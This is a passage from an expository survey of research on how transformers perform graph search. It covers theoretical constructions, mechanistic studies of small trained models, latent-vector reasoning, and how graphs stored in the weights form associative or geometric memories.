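Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, removed that advantage. Their transformer also performs depth-first search with two layers, the second of which has two heads, but it writes only node names and works out everything else from the text. Suppose it has written 0, 3, 8, 6, 8 and must now leave node 8. The forward head gives a positive score to each node that 8 links to, then subtracts the same amount from every node already in the trace. Node 6 is in the trace, so its score is zero. The backtracking head combines the moves into and out of 8, which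 are the arrival from 3, the departure to 6 and the return from 6. The departure and the return cancel, leaving a smaller positive score on 3, so the model writes "3". An unvisited neighbour would have scored higher, so the model backtracks only when the current node has no unvisited neighbours.

Ma and Sojoudi proved that a single layer can't do this efficiently. The two ends of a link are separate tokens in the prompt, and the first layer brings them together. Without it, the network's size, measured as heads times width times precision, has to grow with the square of the number of nodes, *N*, on densely linked graphs. With two layers, a size proportional to *N* log *N* is enough. The network is still wide by practical standards, because each vector needs room for every node in the graph.

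### Following many links without writing

The layers can follow a chain much faster than one link at a time by using a method called pointer doubling.

Suppose an early layer has given every block a pointer to the block directly above it, so b3 points to b34 and b34 points to b26. In the next layer, the position for b3 looks up b34 and copies its pointer, so b3 now points to b26, two blocks up. All the other blocks do the same at the same time, so b26 now points to b46. The distance doubles with each layer, so in the next one b3 copies b26's pointer and reaches b46, four blocks up. If a top block points to itself, one more layer takes b3's pointer to b37 at the top.

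Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, analysed a task in which a model has to find an earlier occurrence of a token, take the token after it, and repeat this *k* times. They proved that ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers are enough, which is four layers for 7 repetitions, ten for 309 and eleven for 1,000. They also showed that the number of layers has to grow with log *k* if a standard conjecture about parallel computing is true. The transformers they trained showed the same threshold.

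This weakens the argument from the High Towers results, which assumed one link per layer. In principle, ten layers with a table of links could connect a block with the top of a tower 309 links away without any written steps or map.

It is less clear whether they could do it on the actual prompts, because a token can't attend to later ones. If (on b34 b3) comes before (on b26 b34) in the prompt, the position for the first fact can't retrieve b26 from the second. A shuffled list of 309 links contains many such pairs. The model could do the doubling at positions after the list, but it would need many of them or very wide vectors. Reasoning tokens could provide those positions whatever words they contain, which is one way even meaningless filler tokens might help. Sanford and colleagues' task avoids the problem because every hop goes back to an earlier part of the text.

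Ma and Sojoudi combined doubling with written search. Before each move, their deeper models check whether any unvisited neighbour has a route to the target within a certain distance. If so, the search goes that way, and otherwise it proceeds as an ordinary depth-first search. For *k* layers, with *k* at least 3, this look-ahead covers the following number of hops from the current node:

*L* = 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

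Three layers give a look-ahead of 2, four give 3, ten give 129 and twelve give 513. In the small path-star graph, node 5 is three hops from the root, so a model with four layers would write 7, 1, 5 and never enter the wrong branches. The theorem dates from November 2026 and has a computer-checked proof. It assumes that tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which a standard language model does not allow. The model checks only whether a neighbour is close enough to the target, so its route may not be the shortest.

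These results suggest that the two explanations can overlap. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, the vector for each link holds the set of nodes within reach of it, and this set grows at every layer. In a path-star graph, these sets overlap for links in the same branch but not for links in different branches. The vectors would therefore reflect closeness over many links, much as a geometric memory should. Yet the model would have built them step by step from a plain table of links, for that one prompt.

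### From possible weights to trained models

Everything so far concerns weights that someone could write down. Training might not find those weights, and a particular model might not use them. Papers on expressive power sometimes make it easy to confuse what is possible with what models learn and use.

Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training their two-layer model to predict each next node in correct depth-first traces teaches it to search any directed graph with the same number of nodes, including graphs it has never seen. In a test with 16-node graphs, the model reached a point in training where it chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations, taken from 300 random graphs.

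However, the theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and parts of the second by hand, and trained only the matrices that determine which tokens match. The training data consisted of every relabelling of a single graph, in which one node has several children and the trace visits each in turn. The starting weights also matter, because the backtracking head may never become active if they are all equal. The theorem is good evidence that this kind of search is learnable, though no one trains language models under these conditions.

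*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to how companies train reasoning models, because it uses no example traces. The model explores a hidden tree, sees only its current node and whether that node is a dead end or the goal, and earns a reward only for reaching the goal. It first trains on trees one level deep, where it learns to return from a failed leaf and try a different one. On trees two levels deep, it learns to leave a node once it has tried all its children. Yang, Huang and colleagues proved that this training is enough for the model to search deeper trees. One attention head tracks the branches it has tried, and the other detects failure. If the goal is more likely to be in some branches than in others, and later rewards count for less, the model learns to try the likelier branches first.

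This setting also assumes simplified attention and perfectly regular trees. A more important limitation here is that the tree is hidden. The model can find out what lies down a branch only by going there, so it must search to succeed. In Blocksworld, the prompt shows the whole arrangement. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for tracing towers in text, but it would reward pointer doubling or using a stored map just as much if either gave the right answer.

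Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, studied all three questions in one setting. Their models explore an unknown tree in which each visited node comes with a noisy estimate of how promising it is. They constructed weights that carry out several search strategies exactly, and transformers trained from scratch learned to imitate those strategies. But Qwen3-8B, an existing open model with eight billion parameters, did no better on the task than picking an unexplored node at random, and it did worse with its reasoning mode turned on. Frontier models are far stronger, so the result doesn't carry over to Gemini 3 Pro. It does show that a transformer can fail to use a search procedure when a problem calls for one, even though transformers can represent and learn such procedures. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on search traces improved its performance, so its architecture was not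 the cause of its poor results.

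## What small transformers learn when trained to search

Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch on a search task know which algorithms would solve it, so they can check whether the model has learned one of them. Two 2024 studies did this with models that answered without reasoning tokens, which meant any search had to happen in their layers.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model to find paths in 16-node trees where each node has at most two children. The prompt lists the tree's 15 links in shuffled order, then gives a goal leaf and the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had never seen.

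The model works backwards from the goal. Its first layer copies the upper node of each link to the position of the lower node, and copies the goal to the last position in the text, where the model makes its prediction. In the second layer, attention at the last position finds the link that ends in the goal and retrieves the node above it. Each later layer repeats the lookup one level higher, so six layers can climb five levels. In the introduction's small graph, if the goal is 5, the second layer would retrieve 1, the third 7 and the fourth 0, and the model could then write "7" as its first step.

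To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues took pairs of trees that have the same node a certain number of levels above the goal. They picked out the attention head that should retrieve this node and replaced its output on one tree with its output on the other. If the head only retrieves this node, the replacement should not hurt the model's performance, and for paths of up to five links it barely did.

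For longer paths, the model also builds pieces of path that start from other nodes, using positions whose contents it no longer needs, such as the commas between links. It then joins these pieces to the one that leads up from the goal. If the goal's piece runs B → C → goal and another runs A → E → B, the model can jump from B to A without climbing each level. When the researchers overwrote these positions with material from other trees, predictions stayed the same for paths of up to four links, barely changed for paths of five, and got considerably worse for longer paths.

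If the pieces don't connect, the last two layers give a higher probability to children of the current node that are not leaves. This is a sensible guess, since any leaf other than the goal is a dead end. The model combines a real search of limited depth with a rule of thumb, and we couldn't tell from its accuracy alone where it switches between them.

### Sets of reachable nodes

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles, where several links can lead into a node as well as out of it. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next node on a path between them. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, roughly the number of links the model has to follow before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Randomly generated graphs usually have a lookahead of one or two, and a model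 trained on them had low accuracy at a lookahead of five. The same six-layer architecture became almost perfect when every lookahead up to 20 was equally common in training and simple cues no longer revealed the answer.

To find out how the successful models worked, Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the prediction. They found that each node's vector stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. Each layer expands this set by adding the set of a node already in it. If node 1's set contains 3, and node 3's set contains 5, the next layer adds 5 to node 1's set. This happens for all nodes at once, so the sets can double in size at every layer. The algorithm is much like the pointer doubling in the previous section, but it extends to graphs with forks, and the models learned it through ordinary training. It accounted for almost all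 of the 2,000 inputs they examined.

The models did not learn the most efficient form of this set-merging method, since they often merged smaller sets than they could have. A model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could search almost any graph in that range and could also manage lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

As in Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead models, the layers build these sets from scratch for each prompt, and tokens can attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models do not allow.

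Training failed more often as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and on the largest graphs hardly any learned the task. Larger models did no better on graphs of 31 nodes. The researchers took this as a sign that scale alone would not produce robust search, but acknowledged that much larger models might behave differently. Frontier models have since solved planning problems with thousands of blocks, but they had been through pretraining and reinforcement learning and used long reasoning traces.

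### Learning from written steps

The clearest case of written tokens holding an algorithm's state comes from a simpler kind of task. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer models on problems such as parity. The model reads a string of zeros and ones and writes, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, so each written token is the complete state of the procedure at that point.

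In the trained model, the first attention layer finds the marker at the end of the input, from which the model can work out how many steps it has already written. The second layer uses this count to fetch the next input digit, and the feedforward network combines that digit with the last written token to produce the new state. The attention pattern did not depend on the digits. Cabannes and colleagues then took a model that had learned only to copy its input and retrained just the second feedforward network on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy, so the part of the model that moves through the steps is separate from the part that applies the rule at each step.

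A search is harder, because the model has to work out where to go next. Saparov and colleagues gave their models a graph and the nodes that a depth-first search had visited so far, and trained them to predict the next node. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, which is consistent with the two-layer constructions in the previous section. Learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples, but not less computation. The researchers also split each step in two, so that the model first chose a visited node with an unvisited child and then named the child, but the same difficulty appeared.

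Part of the problem may be that a trace scatters the information the search needs. Before a depth-first search leaves a node, it has to check that it has visited all the node's children, whose names may be spread over hundreds of tokens. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of this check on trees in which *k* leaves hang from one root. The chance of a fully correct check fell roughly as *r*ᵏ, where *r* is the chance of retrieving one child correctly. If *r* were 99%, a check of four children would succeed 96% of the time and a check of 64 only 53%.

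Models learned breadth-first traces reliably because those traces included the queue of nodes still to visit. They learned depth-first traces just as reliably once each step listed the children already visited. Ma and Sojoudi constructed weights that can check all the children in a single operation, so the obstacle with depth-first traces is learning them.

Phua and colleagues found another problem that remained even when every step spelled out the current state. They compared searches that reach the same state by different routes. The decision to continue or back up should depend only on the state, yet models trained on whole traces sometimes made different decisions depending on the route. Blocking attention to earlier steps forced the decisions to agree. This complicates the simulation hypothesis, because a model can write what looks like a search while basing its choices partly on irrelevant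 features of the text so far.

### Why a wasteful trace can teach more

*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a shortest-path task, a less efficient algorithm produced better training traces than a more efficient one. One might expect the reverse if reasoning tokens carry out an algorithm. The task is to find the lowest-cost route from the first layer of a graph to the last. Each graph has up to seven layers, with up to six nodes per layer, and every link has a cost. Each step of a trace gives a partial route and its total cost.

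The efficient traces average 33 steps and use dynamic programming, which finds the cheapest route to every node in one layer before moving to the next. The inefficient traces go depth-first, extending the current route as far as possible. They average 58 steps because they redo the later parts whenever they find a cheaper way to an earlier node. Both kinds contain only correct statements and end with an optimal route.

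After training on 128 million tokens, the three-layer model trained on depth-first traces found optimal answers on new graphs more often than the model trained on efficient traces with the same token budget, despite seeing about a third fewer examples. The gap was larger when both models trained on the same number of graphs. Extra length does not explain the gap, since repeating every efficient step produced 65-step traces and slightly worse results. Choosing the next route at random produced traces averaging 43 steps and the worst results of the three search orders.

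Alberghi and colleagues suggest that what matters is how predictable a trace is. A depth-first trace usually continues the route it has just written, so the next token is easier to predict, and models trained on these traces were indeed more confident about it. They compared only a handful of trace types, so the explanation is plausible but not established. It does fit another of their results. When a model trained on the randomly ordered traces always picked the most likely token, it wrote about 62 steps instead of 43, which is closer to the length of the depth-first traces, even though it was never trained on those.

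The result seems to conflict with the trouble Phua and colleagues had with depth-first search. The difference is probably in what each step records. When a step gives a partial route and its cost, the model can find most of what it needs next in the line it just wrote, but when a step only lists visited nodes, that information is scattered.

Some evidence suggests that the depth-first models learned a procedure. Around the start of the second pass through the training data, the share of steps that built on the best partial routes rose from 50% to 98%, and the share whose cost matched the route from 33% to 97%. Models trained without traces failed on the larger graphs. However, the researchers did not examine the activations or alter the written steps to see whether the answer changed, and they tested only graphs within the range of sizes used in training.

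A wasteful trace is therefore not evidence against the simulation hypothesis. Training may lead a model to run a long procedure faithfully because the steps are easy to predict, even when a shorter procedure exists.

### Search in vectors instead of words

A written token usually names a single node, but the vector a latent-reasoning model feeds back into itself can represent several nodes at once, such as all those a breadth-first search has reached. Researchers have looked for such sets in models trained with Coconut, a widely used method. They usually test these models on ProsQA, a puzzle made of statements like "every wug is a blicket", in which the model must decide which of two candidates the statements lead to.

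Signs of breadth-first search in a model's latent steps are weak evidence that the model relies on those steps. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found the same signs in a control model that used fixed learned tokens instead of passing vectors forward. Removing the latent steps from the Coconut model lowered its accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8% on the graph task, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic problems. The same method can therefore produce steps that matter for one task and not for another.

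Pretraining also affects whether a model relies on latent steps. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-2 on ProsQA and measured 99.0% accuracy with or without latent steps. The final answer was already visible in the activations before the first step. But a two-layer model trained from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA dropped from 94.5% to 13.8% when they removed its latent steps.

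### Five versions of one model

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, therefore trained models from scratch and relied on interventions as well as patterns. Their five versions of a four-layer model differ in what happens between the prompt and the answer. They trained all five on the same 400,000 problems, an extended form of ProsQA in which the right candidate is 3 to 6 hops from the starting node, the root. They then tested the models on problems with 7 to 12 hops.

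| Version | Between prompt and answer | Accuracy at 7–12 hops | Misleading cue that changes its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | nothing | low | links into the candidates |
| Written proof | the shortest path from the root to the right candidate | lowest | links around the root's neighbours |
| Pause tokens | six copies of one learned vector | low | links into the candidates |
| Full latent | six vectors passed forward, with the prompt still available for the answer | high | little effect |
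| Bottleneck latent | six vectors passed forward, which alone determine the answer | highest | little effect |

On problems with 3 to 6 hops, the latent models were nearly perfect, and models with pause tokens were almost as accurate. The written-proof model was also accurate, but its accuracy fell as the number of hops grew. The latent models were trained only on prompts and answers, so they had never seen a correct intermediate step.

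The last column comes from a test for shortcuts. Cheng and Zhang report two superficial features of their graphs that reveal the answer, although they write earlier that none does. The right candidate tends to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one. The root's neighbours on the way to the right candidate also tend to have fewer incoming and more outgoing links than its other neighbours.

To test whether the models had learned to use these cues, the researchers made pairs of graphs with the same correct path and the same answer. In one graph, one or two irrelevant links led to the right candidate, and in the other they led to the wrong one. A model that searches should answer both correctly. The change strongly affected the direct and pause-token models but hardly affected the written-proof model. The researchers then made pairs that reversed the cue around the root's neighbours and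 left the candidates' links unchanged. These strongly affected only the written-proof model, changing both its first written step and its final answer.

The first cue is useless on the longer test problems because Cheng and Zhang built each of those graphs from two separate chains of equal length with side branches, and exactly one link leads into each candidate. That alone may explain why the direct and pause-token models did badly, whatever the number of hops.

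### Following the search from step to step

Cheng and Zhang compared the latent models' vectors with the frontiers of a forward search to find out what the models were doing. The frontier at depth *d* is the set of nodes reachable from the root in exactly *d* hops. In the small path-star graph, the frontiers are {0}, {3, 4, 7}, {1, 8, 9} and {2, 5, 6}.

There is no obvious way to compare a set of nodes directly with a list of 256 numbers, so they compared pairs of problems. For each pair, they measured how much the frontiers at depth *d* differed and how much the model's vectors at step *t* differed. If the vector at step *t* stores the frontier at depth *d*, problems with similar frontiers should have similar vectors, and the two sets of differences should correlate.

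In a model that searches forward, the strongest correlation should move to later steps as *d* increases. They scored this from 0 to 1:

diagonality = (*S*_forward − *S*_fixed) / (*S*_best − *S*_fixed)

Each *S* is the sum, over all depths, of how highly the chosen step ranks for that depth. *S*_best uses the best step for every depth, *S*_fixed uses one step for all of them, and *S*_forward uses the best sequence of steps that never goes backwards. The bottleneck model scored highest at all depths, followed by the full latent model. The direct and pause-token models showed almost no such progression. The written-proof model showed some, as one would expect from its training. A similar comparison with a search backwards from the candidates showed no consistent pattern in any version.

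Given what Aswal and colleagues found, this correlation would not be convincing on its own. The stronger evidence comes from swapping internal states. Suppose a problem contains two chains:

```
r → a → b → A
s → c → e → B
```

Swapping the destinations of the second links gives r → a → e → B and s → c → b → A. The node names, the order of the statements and the number of links at each node stay the same, but the correct answer for r changes from A to B. Cheng and Zhang ran the model on both versions and inserted its vector at step *t* of the second run into the first. The model then computed the remaining steps with the original prompt still in place.

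If the vectors hold a moving frontier, the transplant should redirect the answer only when the search has already passed the changed link. A change near the root should therefore redirect the answer at early steps, and a deep change only at later ones. The bottleneck model followed this pattern clearly, the full latent model followed it less clearly, and the pause-token model did not follow it at all. The full latent model was nearly as accurate as the bottleneck model on long problems, so good accuracy on them doesn't require such an orderly search.

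The steps do not correspond to single hops, because six steps are enough for 12-hop problems. The bottleneck model also did about equally well with five or seven steps.

To locate the search in the network, the researchers took the 16 attention heads and four feedforward networks that compute each new vector from the last, and replaced them one at a time with their average output, as long as at least 90% of the model's choices stayed the same. Eight of the 20 components remained, and the reduced model agreed with the full model on 91.9% of problems. On other problems with 7 to 12 hops, agreement was 90.9%, compared with 55.8% when eight components were chosen at random. Transplanting vectors in the reduced model redirected the answer almost as often as in the full model.

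One attention head in the last layer does the lookup described in the previous section. Its keys carry the first node of each statement and its values carry the second, so a query for the nodes reached so far retrieves the nodes that follow. The feedforward network in that layer helps build the next vector from those nodes, and the same components repeat the operation at the next step. Several heads also compare the current vector with the two candidates.

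However, the eight components cover only the latent steps. The complete network still processes the prompt, and the vectors it computes for the candidates already contain information about the graph around them. Some of the search may happen during this processing, as when Brinkmann and colleagues' model climbed a tree from its goal. That would help explain how six steps can cover 12 hops.

The bottleneck model works as the simulation hypothesis describes, except that it stores its state in vectors instead of text. These vectors track the search as it moves outwards from the root, rather than holding a fixed map from which the model reads the answer.

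### Why the written proofs failed

The model that wrote out its steps did worst on long problems, probably because of the proof format rather than because written steps are a poor way to search. Every proof in training gave the shortest path from the root to the right candidate, without exploration, dead ends or backtracking. The model therefore has to choose a branch in its first written statement, before it has any written work to build on. Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same difficulty in path-star graphs. The proof records only the outcome of the search, which has to happen within the model's four layers. Instead of searching, the model learned to guess from the number of links.

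The model's answers still seem to depend on the text. Reversing the cue around the root's neighbours changed the first written step and the answer together, while links into the candidates had little influence. The model may be choosing the wrong branch and then following its proof quite faithfully.

The model that wrote out proofs was also at a disadvantage at 12 hops because it had to write a proof twice as long as any in its training, while the latent models always took six steps.

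Supervising intermediate steps can also encourage shortcuts in models that write no reasoning tokens. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained a transformer to decide whether one node can reach another by applying the same layer repeatedly, with information able to travel only one hop per repetition. After training on up to 5 hops, the model reached 84% accuracy at 10 hops if it had received feedback only on the last repetition, but stayed near the 50% expected from guessing if it had received feedback on every repetition. The models with feedback on every repetition already scored 65 to 69% on 12-hop problems after a single repetition, and they could only have done so by using cues such as the number of links. But Chen required the final answer at each repetition, long before the model could have computed it, whereas a proof provides correct intermediate steps, so the two kinds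 of supervision are only partly comparable.

Training on traces that include the search itself has worked better, at least in the simplified setting where Ma and Sojoudi used depth-first traces with backtracking. Cheng and Zhang did not train a model on such traces, or on proofs that work backwards from the candidates, where each step would need only one lookup. They also note that their results come from small models on a synthetic task and may not hold for large pretrained models.

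Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not impose a proof format, so a model can explore in its reasoning text before committing to a solution. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have done this in the 22-step Blocksworld problem. The supervised proofs left no room for such exploration.

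## How a transformer can store a graph as a map in its weights

The small models in the last two sections were given a new graph in every prompt. If every example comes from the same graph, training can store that graph in the weights, as either an associative or a geometric memory. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare an associative memory to a table of which countries are adjacent and a geometric memory to an atlas.

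### Two formulas for a stored link

In both cases a short formula gives the score that the model assigns to node *v* as the next token after node *u*. For an associative memory, the formula is:

score(*u*, *v*) = Φ(*u*)ᵀ *W* Φ(*v*)

Φ(*u*) is the vector for node *u*, and it contains no information about the graph. Theorists usually assume these vectors are random, because random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles, so their dot products are close to zero. The matrix *W* stores all the links as the sum of Φ(*u*)Φ(*v*)ᵀ over every linked pair. When the model multiplies *W* by the vector for node 7, the terms for 7's links remain and the others almost vanish. If every vector has length one, the dot product of the result with another node's vector is about 1 when that node is linked to 7 and about 0 otherwise.

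This is the usual account of how networks store facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that such a memory's capacity grows in proportion to its number of parameters. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), a study of the training method Muon, reviews recent work that builds on the same idea.

A geometric memory has no table between the two vectors:

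score(*u*, *v*) = Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*)

Training now has to arrange the vectors themselves so that their dot products reproduce the graph's links. In the simplest case, the dot products directly measure how close two nodes are over many hops. The fuller definition from Noroozizadeh and colleagues allows the vectors to be in any layer. It also doesn't require the dot products to measure closeness directly, provided that a probe (a simple classifier or regression trained on a model's internal activations) can recover it.

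A model can encode a graph in dot products without storing a map. For example, the nodes of a line could have the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) and so on. Each vector has a dot product of 1 with its neighbours and 0 with every other node, however far away, so the model would have stored a lookup table in another form.

### A line of four nodes

The smallest useful example is a line, a–b–c–d. Its adjacency matrix has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair:

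```
     a  b  c  d
a    0  1  0  0
b    1  0  1  0
c    0  1  0  1
d    0  0  1  0
```

An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of four numbers, one per node, that keeps its shape when the matrix multiplies it. The eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. The four eigenvalues are 1.618, 0.618, −0.618 and −1.618, and the matrix is the sum of four parts, one for each. Keeping only the parts for the two largest gives every node a vector of two numbers, its entry in each eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue:

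| Node | Vector | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0.47, 0.47) | 45° |
| b | (0.77, 0.29) | 21° |
| c | (0.77, −0.29) | −21° |
| d | (0.47, −0.47) | −45° |

The vectors spread out in the same order as the nodes on the line. Their dot products are 0.50 for a–b, 0.22 for a–c and 0 for a–d, where the exact table has 1, 0 and 0. Although the matrix contained only direct links, the scores now reflect that c is closer to a than d is. They are less precise, however, and the score for the direct link a–b is half its exact value.

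Longer vectors would not bring these scores closer to the table overall, because a set of vectors multiplied by itself can only produce parts with positive eigenvalues, and this line has just two. In the exact solution above, with its pairs of ones, every node scores 2 with itself, twice as much as with a neighbour. The map has the same problem to a lesser degree, since b scores 0.67 with itself and 0.50 with a. A model that uses such a map needs some way to avoid predicting the node it has just read.

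Large eigenvalues carry information about distance because their patterns contribute most to the counts of long walks. Multiplying the adjacency matrix by itself counts the two-hop walks between each pair of nodes, and further multiplications count longer walks. Each multiplication also scales every pattern by its eigenvalue. After ten hops, the pattern for 1.618 has grown 123-fold, while the pattern for 0.618 has shrunk to less than a hundredth of its original size.

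The negative eigenvalues also matter in practice. The pattern for −1.618 switches sign from each node to the next, so it pushes neighbours apart and pulls together nodes two hops apart. Networks with a layer between input and output can use such patterns to lower a node's score with itself, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this zigzag pattern in several of their models. It usually disappeared when they added a link from each node to itself. On the four-node line, adding these links would raise every eigenvalue by one, which would weaken the zigzag by moving its eigenvalue from −1.618 to −0.618.

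### Ten thousand branches

The main experiment tests whether a model can use a map to plan. Noroozizadeh and colleagues built path-star graphs with 5,000 or 10,000 branches and trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on one graph at a time. The model learned every link separately, in both directions, but saw complete paths to only 75% of the leaves. The researchers tested it on the remaining leaves.

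In the strictest version, the path examples trained the model only on the choice of branch, not on the rest of the path. A random guess among 10,000 branches would be right 0.01% of the time. The transformer chose correctly for every unseen leaf on some graphs, and its accuracy was far above chance on the others. The same kind of model stays at chance when the prompt supplies the graph, even if the graph is tiny.

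The researchers give 50,000 nodes as the largest graph size, which matches a graph with 10,000 branches of five nodes each. But their settings also list a graph with 10,000 longer branches, which would have about 90,000 nodes by their definition. Earlier successes with stored graphs involved at most about 200 nodes, or questions of only two hops.

The model can learn the branch choice without help from the rest of the path. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained it on the branch choice alone, and it still succeeded. Their training on whole paths also showed no sign of such help. If later nodes had helped to teach the branch choice, the model should have learned the path from the leaf backwards, since the node just before the leaf is the easiest to find, but they saw no such order.

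### Why a chain of lookups should be hard to learn

With an associative memory, the model would have to trace the path back from the leaf, over the reported 6 to 10 hops. Twelve layers are enough for this, so the difficulty is in learning to do it.

Suppose that at each of ten steps the model could perform any of four operations, only one of which is the right lookup. There are about a million possible sequences, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the chain. A single wrong lookup usually makes the answer no better than a guess. Gradient descent improves a model through small changes that each lower its error, and here almost no small change does.

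Training can get around this by giving feedback after every hop or by starting with short chains. The path-star experiment does neither. The model gets feedback only on the first node, and all the paths have the same length and share only the root. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), which uses chains of facts stored in the weights, also describes such tasks as difficult for ordinary transformers to learn.

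However, nobody has proved that this particular task is hard. Many of the theorems show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn. The stronger results for a fixed function extend to chains of facts in the prompt, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave the link to stored facts as an open problem.

If training has pulled the vectors of each branch's nodes close together, a single comparison can replace the whole chain, however long the branch is. This is the comparison described in the introduction, between the leaf's vector and those of the root's neighbours. The network's structure suits it well, because the same table of vectors is used for input and output, and a token's output score is the dot product of its vector with the final layer's output. If the layers preserve the leaf's vector and add something that favours neighbours of the root, the correct node gets the highest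 score.

### Testing for the map

The node vectors do have this arrangement. A leaf's vector was generally closer to the vector for the first node of its own branch than to those for the other nodes next to the root, even on branches whose full paths never appeared in training. This similarity fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the model relies on it.

A stronger test was to freeze the node vectors at their random starting values and train everything else. The model failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data, whereas the normal model began to improve within about 2,000. Noroozizadeh and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that an associative memory can't learn the chain. But freezing the vectors also removes many trainable numbers. With 50,000 nodes and 384 numbers per node, the table of node vectors has about 19 million entries, nearly as many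 as the twelve layers combined. The failure therefore supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the model needs to adjust its node vectors.

The map forms even without training on paths. A transformer trained only on links still placed each leaf near the first node of its branch. When the researchers then trained this model to choose the branch, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen leaves, but lost it as training continued. They attribute this loss to the damage that later training often does to stored facts, so they mixed links and paths in their main experiments.

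The direction of the links made a large difference. The model failed to produce paths in either direction when it had only links from the root outwards. With only the reversed links, it could often write the path from the leaf back to the root, which takes one lookup per node, but it failed at the forward path. It needed both kinds of link to choose the branch. Language models often can't recall a fact in the opposite direction from the one they learned (the reversal curse), so one-way links may have prevented the model from reading its map. It is also possible that they prevented the map from forming, but on small graphs a map did form from one-way links, which slightly favours the first explanation.

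The researchers also gave the model five to ten meaningless "pause tokens" between the leaf and the answer. These made learning faster, and adding more of them helped more. The pause tokens contain no intermediate results, so they shouldn't be read as one hop each. They give the model extra positions to compute in, but don't add serial steps the way reasoning tokens do.

Mamba, a type of network that passes a running state along the text instead of attending to earlier tokens, also solved the task, so attention wasn't necessary. Its map was clearer than the transformer's when both were trained only on links. On small graphs, even a network with one layer between its input and output tables formed a map.

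To make planning harder, the researchers gave every node along a path two children, so that the model had to choose a branch repeatedly. The transformer still did better than chance, but it did much worse when the test leaves were all in parts of the graph from which it had seen no full paths.

### Four explanations that fail

A table and a map can both fit the links perfectly. Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered four familiar explanations for why training might produce the map rather than the table, and rejected all of them.

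Maps also formed in models trained only on single links, so path-finding practice cannot be the whole reason that models organise their memory this way, though it might contribute.

A lack of room for a table doesn't explain the map either. On a rough reading of the theorem by Nichani and colleagues, one feedforward layer with vectors of 384 numbers can store about 147,000 associations, and the 50,000-node graph needs only about 100,000, counting both directions. On small graphs, a single layer trained with frozen node vectors memorised every link as a table. The same network formed a map when the vectors could change, even without weight decay or dropout, two common techniques that discourage memorising.

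In wide networks, gradient descent finds a lookup table sooner than a map. If the training objective is just to raise the scores of linked pairs, the first update to *W* adds Φ(*u*)Φ(*v*)ᵀ for every link, which is the lookup table. With the usual objective, a table took two steps to form on small graphs and a map took 100 to 200. The comparison isn't quite even, because the table formed at a learning rate too high for a map. With vectors of 32 numbers instead of 512, the table took about 500 steps on two of the graphs. The large path-star models have far more nodes than dimensions, so it isn't clear that a table was the easier solution for them.

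The last candidate is that a map is a shorter description of the graph. A table needs space for every link, and a map needs space for every node. A path-star graph has almost equal numbers of both, so the map saves nothing. With *d* branches and paths of length ℓ, the estimates per node are:

- for a table, log₂ *d* + log₂ ℓ bits
- for a map, log₂ *d* × log₂ ℓ bits

For 10,000 branches and paths of length 6, that is about 16 bits for the table and 34 for the map, ignoring constant factors. The argument applies only to sparse graphs. In a network with many more links than nodes, a map could well be the shorter description.

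### Spectral bias

To find out where the map comes from, the researchers removed everything between the input and output tables. This leaves a simple model called Node2Vec, which computes only Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*). When it is trained on single links, its vectors come to consist mainly of the broad patterns with the largest eigenvalues, a tendency called spectral bias.

If *V* is the table of node vectors, each training step changes it by:

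Δ*V* = η*CV*, where *C* = (*T* − *P*) + (*T* − *P*)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, *T* holds the correct probabilities for the next node (equal for all of a node's neighbours), and *P* holds the model's current probabilities. *C* therefore measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct ones.

The four-node line shows how this filters the patterns. The vectors start random and nearly at right angles to each other. If they are long enough, each node has a high score only with itself, so *P* begins as a matrix with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of *C* are then 0.08, −0.92, −3.08 and −4.08, and their patterns change sign zero, one, two and three times along the line. Patterns with negative eigenvalues shrink, and the last two shrink more than three times as fast as the second. The second pattern orders the nodes, with large positive values at a and large negative values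 at d.

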